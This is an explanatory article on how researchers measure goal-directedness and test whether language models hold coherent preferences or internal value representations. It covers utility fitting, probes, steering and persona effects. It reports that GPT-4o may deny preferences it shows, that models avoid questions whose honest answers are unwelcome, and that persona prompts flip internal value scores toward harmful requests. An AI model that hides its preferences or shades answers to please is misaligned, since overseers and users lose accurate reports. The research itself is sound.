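| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

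These numbers are negative logarithms of probabilities, so the difference of about 6.9 for the triangle that went straight to a balloon means that "agent" is more than 900 times as probable as "device". The slow triangle also counts as an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. The random triangle shows a weakness of the method, which allows only these two answers and gives "device" a probability of 92% even though neither description predicts the path well.

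Whether a system looks like an agent also depends on which goals the observer allows. One triangle headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent description scored 30.3 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. When they required a single goal, the agent description scored 92.1, and the triangle looked like a device. If the triangle had been looking for something other than a balloon, none of the allowed goals would have described its behavior.

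A system can be classed as an agent even if it doesn't plan or store a goal. Orseau and colleagues count a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, as strongly agent-like even though it only reacts to the current position. The network can choose strong moves without searching through possible continuations. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts its moves well. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

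### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a system a score instead of one of two labels. The score measures how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues some utility function than by assuming that it acts at random.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility function is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each one take the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Of these behaviours, the best predictor of the mouse's moves is the one that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is the average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves, which is 0.8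 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A coin flip scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

An observer who doesn't know an agent's utility function can search a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. She must be able to run different policies in the agent's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough, but she doesn't need a causal diagram.

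Doubling every utility or adding the same constant to each doesn't change the score, and the score is zero if the agent's actions can't affect the utility. The score also depends on how hard a goal is to achieve. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four and gave the agent an optimal policy each time. The agent's score for the official goal fell as the target grew, because success became less surprising. But its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to be aiming only at those.

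A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely the mouse's results would be by chance, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. They suggest giving a negative score to an agent that does worse than chance. The sign then shows whether the mouse tends to get the cheese or avoid it, but not whether a mouse that avoids the cheese dislikes it or wants it and is bad at getting it.

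The score also depends on which utility functions the observer considers. If she allows utility functions over the agent's own actions, every agent that never acts randomly gets the highest possible score, including a robot that only twitches. So MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Leaving actions out avoids this problem, but an agent may then get a misleadingly low score if the observer hasn't thought of its goal. They therefore treat a score as evidence about goals, and warn that a low score doesn't show that an agent has none.

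Even a high score can be hard to interpret. Suppose the mouse's choices affect whether it gets the cheese only by determining whether it goes through a certain door. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the mouse will seem at least as goal-directed towards the door as towards the cheese. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show whether it wants to go through the door for that alone or only to get the cheese.

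Small differences between agents can also lead to large differences in their scores. Two policies might differ only in their first move, but if that move takes the agents to different parts of the environment, they may face quite different choices from then on. MacDermott and colleagues accept that examining a system's mechanism could avoid some of these problems, and they hope to apply their measure to the internal states of neural networks.

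### Does agent-like behaviour require an agent-like design?

In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He didn't define either term, and thought part of the problem was to find definitions that made the answer an interesting "yes". He suspected no such definitions could be found.

A giant lookup table can behave like an agent without planning anything. Garrabrant replied that someone or something has to fill in the table, and that perhaps the only practical way to find a table that behaves so well is to use an agent. He therefore conjectured that there must be an agent-like architecture in the program, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The table that got its orderly choices from its author's ranking fits this conjecture. But knowing that there was an agent in a machine's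 history is little help in working out what is inside the machine now.

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment. The model must be more accurate if the agent performs better or its goals take more steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model.

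The proof shows how to recover the model by giving the agent instructions. Suppose a lever delivers food 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals for 100 presses, getting food at most 50 times or getting it more than 50 times, and the agent indicates its choice with its first action. A good agent will choose the second goal, but if the experimenter keeps raising the threshold, it will switch to the first at around 70. The switching point gives roughly the agent's estimate of how often the lever delivers food.

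This result is the closest anyone has come to inferring what an agent contains from its behavior, but it has two limits. First, the experimenter recovers the model from the agent's policy, so a lookup table with the same policy would "contain" the same model in this loose sense. Second, the model describes how the world works, while the goals come from the experimenter's instructions. The theorem therefore lets us infer something about the agent's beliefs, but doesn't show that it has a utility function of its own.

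### Two mice and a wire screen

Suppose two mice have always gone to the cheese, whether it was on the left or the right. One moves towards the smell. The other remembers where the cheese is and plans a route to it. Because their observed behaviour is the same, both score 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, and Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives them the same probability of being an agent.

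Now an experimenter puts a wire screen between each mouse and the cheese, with a gap at the far end. The first mouse pushes against the wire because the smell is strongest there. The second walks away from the cheese to reach the gap. A longer record of the earlier trials wouldn't have helped the experimenter predict this difference, because the two mice would have kept making the same choices as each other.

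The experimenter found the difference without looking inside the mice, but she had to think of using the screen. If she had known that the first mouse steered by smell, she could have predicted that it would get stuck and that it would follow a cheese-scented cloth into a trap. Without that knowledge, she can only keep trying new situations, and she may not have tried the one that shows how the two mice differ.

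## What have tests of language models found?

A language model is easier to study than the mice in two ways. An experimenter can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, and if she starts a new conversation each time, no answer affects the next. If the model is "open-weight", meaning that its developer has published the numbers that make it up, she can also record and change anything that happens inside it. Researchers have used both advantages to look for a utility function.

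### Five hundred states of the world

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, they usually asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders.

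To turn the answers into utilities, they used a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1 and property rights for AIs have an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should pick the parrot about 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the averages and variances that best reproduced a model's answers, then checked how well these predicted other answers.

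The fit was better for larger models, which also had clearer preferences. For the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes, compared with 25% if choices were made by coin flip. Larger models also came closer to following expected utility theory, even when the question didn't mention probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was.

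Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They found that the utility of N units of something usually fits a curve of the form a ln N + b. Suppose a is 1 for lives saved in either of two countries, but b is 2.3 higher for one of them. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other country. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it may deny such preferences when asked directly. An exchange rate like this means little if the utilities change with how the researchers ask the questions.

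### Always answering "A"

When a model had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often gave the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues think models express indifference this way when they have to pick a letter. Averaging the answers over both orders of the outcomes turns "always A" into an even split, and it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new answers. If these outcomes had been far apart in the model's ranking, treating them as ties would have made the predictions worse.

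An even split is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't rank one outcome far above the other, but the model may be either indifferent between them or unable to compare them. One way to find out would be to make one outcome slightly better and see whether the model then favours it. A small pay rise, for example, settles a choice between two equally good jobs but not between two incomparable ones.

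The order of the options can matter even when a model has a preference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of investments with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and avoided any that were clearly worse than another. But moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was clearly worse. Their rankings were more stable, and these effects mattered only when a model was nearly indifferent. In the camera experiment, adding a clearly worse option reversed the majority's choice.

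### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues used a harder test than comparing assorted outcomes. They turned each of several statements from the same set into a seven-step ladder, on which one valuable feature gets steadily stronger. For example, if a statement says that a city protects its old trees, the city might protect them only from vandals on a lower step, and from builders as well on a higher one. They then used another language model to remove unclear ladders, which left 100.

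Ajayi and colleagues then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model sometimes chooses the trees over a new concert hall, it should choose better-protected trees over the same concert hall at least as often. For each ladder and each competing statement, they checked whether the model's rate of choosing the ladder's option fell from any step to the next. The table shows how often the rate never fell across a ladder's steps, for the six models they tested both with and without "reasoning", in which a model works through a question before answering.

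| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average score over all 16 set-ups was 59.5%. Reasoning raised the scores of five of these six models, most of all the smallest GPT-5.4 model, but lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% without reasoning.

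The models could usually tell which of two steps on the same ladder was better, choosing the higher one in 97% of direct comparisons. So a model could prefer the fifth step to the fourth, yet choose the fourth over the concert hall more often than it chose the fifth over the concert hall.

These results are weaker evidence against a single ranking than they first appear. Each ladder has six moves, and one move in the wrong direction is enough to fail. If each move independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% of ladders would pass. The steps of a ladder are also close together in value, while three outcomes picked at random from 500 are usually far apart. A model with a slightly imprecise scale of value could therefore produce very few circles among Mazeika's outcomes and still fail many of these tests. In a further check, knowing the step helped to predict new choices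 for about 95% of the ladders.

A high score can also be misleading, because a model passes a test if its choices stay the same all the way up a ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, but on average its choices changed little from the bottom of a ladder to the top. Only 58% of its tests showed a clear trend, the lowest share of any model. It may have passed some tests because it didn't respond to the feature that the researchers were varying. By contrast, a version of GLM-4.5 without any training as an assistant showed a clear trend in 87% of tests, but passed only 10% of them without a fall.

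The models were also more consistent about some subjects than others. With reasoning on, they passed 89% of the tests about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

### Answers in dollars

Some software asks a language model what a customer would pay for various options, then uses the answers to choose for that customer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked two kinds of question: how much this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as attractive as another.

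Suppose a model gives $400 as the most a traveller would pay for one flight and $500 as the most for another. If the flights cost $300 and $350, the first is $100 below the traveller's limit and the second is $150 below. Raising the second price by $50 should therefore make the flights equally attractive. If the model instead gives $20 when asked directly for that increase, its answers don't fit a single utility function measured in dollars.

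All six models gave answers that no such function could fit. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. The typical error of the best-fitting function was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

These were judgements about what somebody else would want, so they don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. A waiter can make contradictory guesses about a customer's tastes and still have consistent tastes of his own. People are also inconsistent when they put prices on things, and Ford and colleagues didn't ask any people the same questions. The study does show that a model's choices could look orderly while its numerical answers were inconsistent.

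### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that says it would prefer a parrot never gets one. To give choices a consequence, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. (For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the work off after about a page, without telling the models in advance.)

In one experiment, models chose between doing a task with a certain number of items and doing it with twice as many. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which questions to answer. They favoured explaining concepts over recommending products or making ethical judgements. They most preferred questions the researchers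 had designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything. They also avoided questions if an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted utilities give such a question about a one in seven chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question without this problem.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that cycles were less common in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 for the questions. But some of the weaker models often chose an option because of its position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because they consider circular choices incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders of the options, so they count a habit of answering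 "A" as indifference rather than incoherence.

Wang and colleagues compare their method to experiments in which people receive what they choose. The method improves on hypothetical questions because the model's choice determines what it does next. However, people in those experiments have a reason to choose honestly because they care what they get, and we are still trying to find out, among other things, whether models care which task they do. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have chosen partly based on what they could answer well.

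In an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about general principles and then about particular cases. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would hit one or two other people. They found that small changes to a case often led models to go against the principle they had endorsed. Wang and colleagues object that the models had no reason to think they were controlling a car, so their answers about the cases were no more "revealed" preferences than their answers about the principles. Some of the general questions weren't even about the model's own preferences. One asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. A model could say yes and, without contradicting itself, pick the richer woman when playing a man choosing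 between two.

### Looking for value inside the model

Every language model contains numbers that look like utilities. Before it writes each word or piece of a word, it gives every possible one a score, then picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. If it has to answer "A" or "B" and their scores are u(A) and u(B), the probability of "A" is

e^(u(A)/τ) / (e^(u(A)/τ) + e^(u(B)/τ)).

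Here τ is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. If "A" has a score of 2 and the other answer has a score of 1, the model answers "A" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Buchanan and Foster show that this formula is exactly a standard random utility model, with the scores as the utilities.

But the scores measure how strongly the model favours a reply, which may have nothing to do with value. A model asked whether Paris is in France will give "yes" a higher score than "no", but this doesn't show that it values Paris being in France. The scores for the same two options can also change from one menu to another, so Buchanan and Foster still had to test whether the models' choices were consistent. To find a representation of value, researchers have to look at what the model computes earlier, while it is reading the options.

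A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change as the text passes through the model's layers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights adjusted so that the sum predicts something researchers are interested in. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and that the predictions were better for larger models. As with recordings from a monkey's neurons, this doesn't show whether the activations affect what the model chooses.

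In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, coding and fiction. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a probe to predict those utilities from the activations at the end of each task's description. For new tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities was about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For tasks on a topic left out of the probe's training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

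The probe's weights also define a direction in which Gilg and colleagues could push Gemma's activations, a technique called steering. They pushed one way while Gemma read one task and the opposite way while it read the other. With the push at full strength, Gemma chose the task they had boosted about 99% of the time. When they reversed the push, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

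This is stronger evidence than the stimulation experiments on monkeys provided, because pushing in the particular direction that tracked utility changed choices as predicted. But none of the methods tried reproduced the effect in Qwen, even though the probe's predictions were more accurate there.

### Is the probe just reading the topic?

If Gemma usually chooses maths over marketing, a probe could predict its choices fairly well just by detecting maths. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained another probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into numbers reflecting its content. The encoder plays no part in Gemma's or Qwen's choices, so its probe should predict them equally well if the probes inside the two models detect only content. It did worse than those probes, especially on new topics.

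They also changed Gemma's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. They wrote 500 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, each with a reply that carried out the request. Normally the probe scored the harmless version 4.52 points higher on average. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful version 1.15 points higher. The encoder's probe, reading the same conversations, scored the harmless version higher in both cases, by 3.23 points normally and 1.01 points with the evil character. The wording of the conversation may explain part of the change in Gemma, but it doesn't easily explain the reversal.

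Milder instructions had similar effects. When the prompt said "you adore cheese", Gemma chose tasks about cheese more often and the probe gave them higher scores. Across many such instructions, changes in the probe's scores correlated with changes in Gemma's choices at about 0.95.

Gemma therefore seems to have a value representation in something close to the strict sense. A single quantity tracks how good very different tasks are, and changing it changes what the model chooses. It is less clear that the quantity is specific to preference, because the same probe also scores true statements higher than false ones. It may represent something broader, such as approval. Gilg and colleagues also found several independent directions that predict preferences, and they don't claim that theirs is the only one.

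### Whose preferences are they?

A language model can have quite different preferences depending on which character it is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The model's usual answers come from the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be, so a utility function that fits those answers may describe only that character.

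To test whether different characters use the same internal representation, Gilg and colleagues took the probe they had trained on Gemma's usual assistant and applied it while Gemma played other characters. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that detected only what the assistant liked should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's utilities. Instead, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with them. Steering along the assistant's direction also worked for every character they tried. On average, it changed how often a character chose a task from about 5% to about 95%. The direction seems to represent what is good according to whichever character Gemma is playing.

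The sharing is only partial, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen, instead of describing one in the prompt, a probe for the assistant revealed almost nothing about the sadist, and vice versa. They also found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same across characters and so might belong to the underlying model.

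So when someone says that a model has a utility function, we need to ask which character it was playing and what was in the prompt. A long conversation or further training might change the character, which makes it harder to predict what the model will do elsewhere.

### Confidence and pleasant states

An internal direction that researchers call "value" may have little to do with which option a model prefers. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) studied Qwen3-8B using conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether it succeeded. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations before and after a paragraph satisfied the rule. Steering Qwen in this direction on maths problems made it less likely to stop and correct itself, while steering it the opposite way made it more likely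 to.

This direction is more like V, the future reward an agent expects, in the formula for reward prediction errors. It seems to track whether the current approach is working rather than how good an option is. Jiang and colleagues also trained models to prefer a particular word. The direction then responded more strongly to that word in the model's own answer, but not when the word was one of the options in the question. Steering the activations for one of those options didn't make the model choose it more often, though it did in Gilg's experiment with Gemma.

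Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, built another direction from passages about pleasant states, such as serenity, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. They first had a model write, without steering, about its experience of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then had it reread the conversation, steering it only during the passages about one zone. After they stopped steering, they asked where it wanted to continue. The text was the same every time, so only the model's stored record of reading it could affect its answer.

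Steering towards pleasant states made the models more likely to choose that zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. This worked reliably in five of the seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues could control its choices almost completely by steering with a direction fitted to those choices. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a direction for pleasant states can't simply replace one that tracks preferences.

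Berg and Kaiser also tried passages about somebody else's visit to the zones. These affected the model's own choice by about the same amount. Steering affected the model's prediction of what a person who had never been to either zone would choose as much as it affected the model's own choice. The model seems to have recorded that the place was good, not that it had enjoyed being there. In one family of models, the effect was nearly absent before the models were trained as assistants, and it emerged mainly when developers trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

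### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Shizgal and Conover's rats worked for the rewards they chose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do too. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people in various countries, saving animals and adopting policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

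They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

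The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected if the prize made no difference. When Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same and told the model to try hard on only one of the two entries, that entry won 76.8% of the time. Entries won 61.2% of the time when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse, and those entries won 40.5% of the time against entries from a prompt with no stated outcome.

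Zhou and Ackerman also checked several simple explanations for the lack of an effect. The models could have done better, since telling them to try hard improved their work. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no offer at all. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. They conclude that coherent preferences in forced choices shouldn't be taken as evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

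Another possible explanation is that the models did not believe a sponsor would pay for anything. They did respond to harmful outcomes, but a model that has learned to avoid anything harmful could do this without believing they would happen. The effect of telling a model to try hard shows that the judges could detect better work, but a model can follow that instruction without being motivated by any reward.

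Another possibility is that a model has preferences but doesn't let them affect the quality of its work. A surgeon may care about some patients more than others and still operate on all of them as carefully as she can. Her preferences would show up elsewhere, such as in which charity she supports. We might expect the same of language models, since developers train assistants to do their tasks well whoever benefits. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Fitted utilities may therefore help to predict what a model recommends, even if they don't predict how well it does its tasks.
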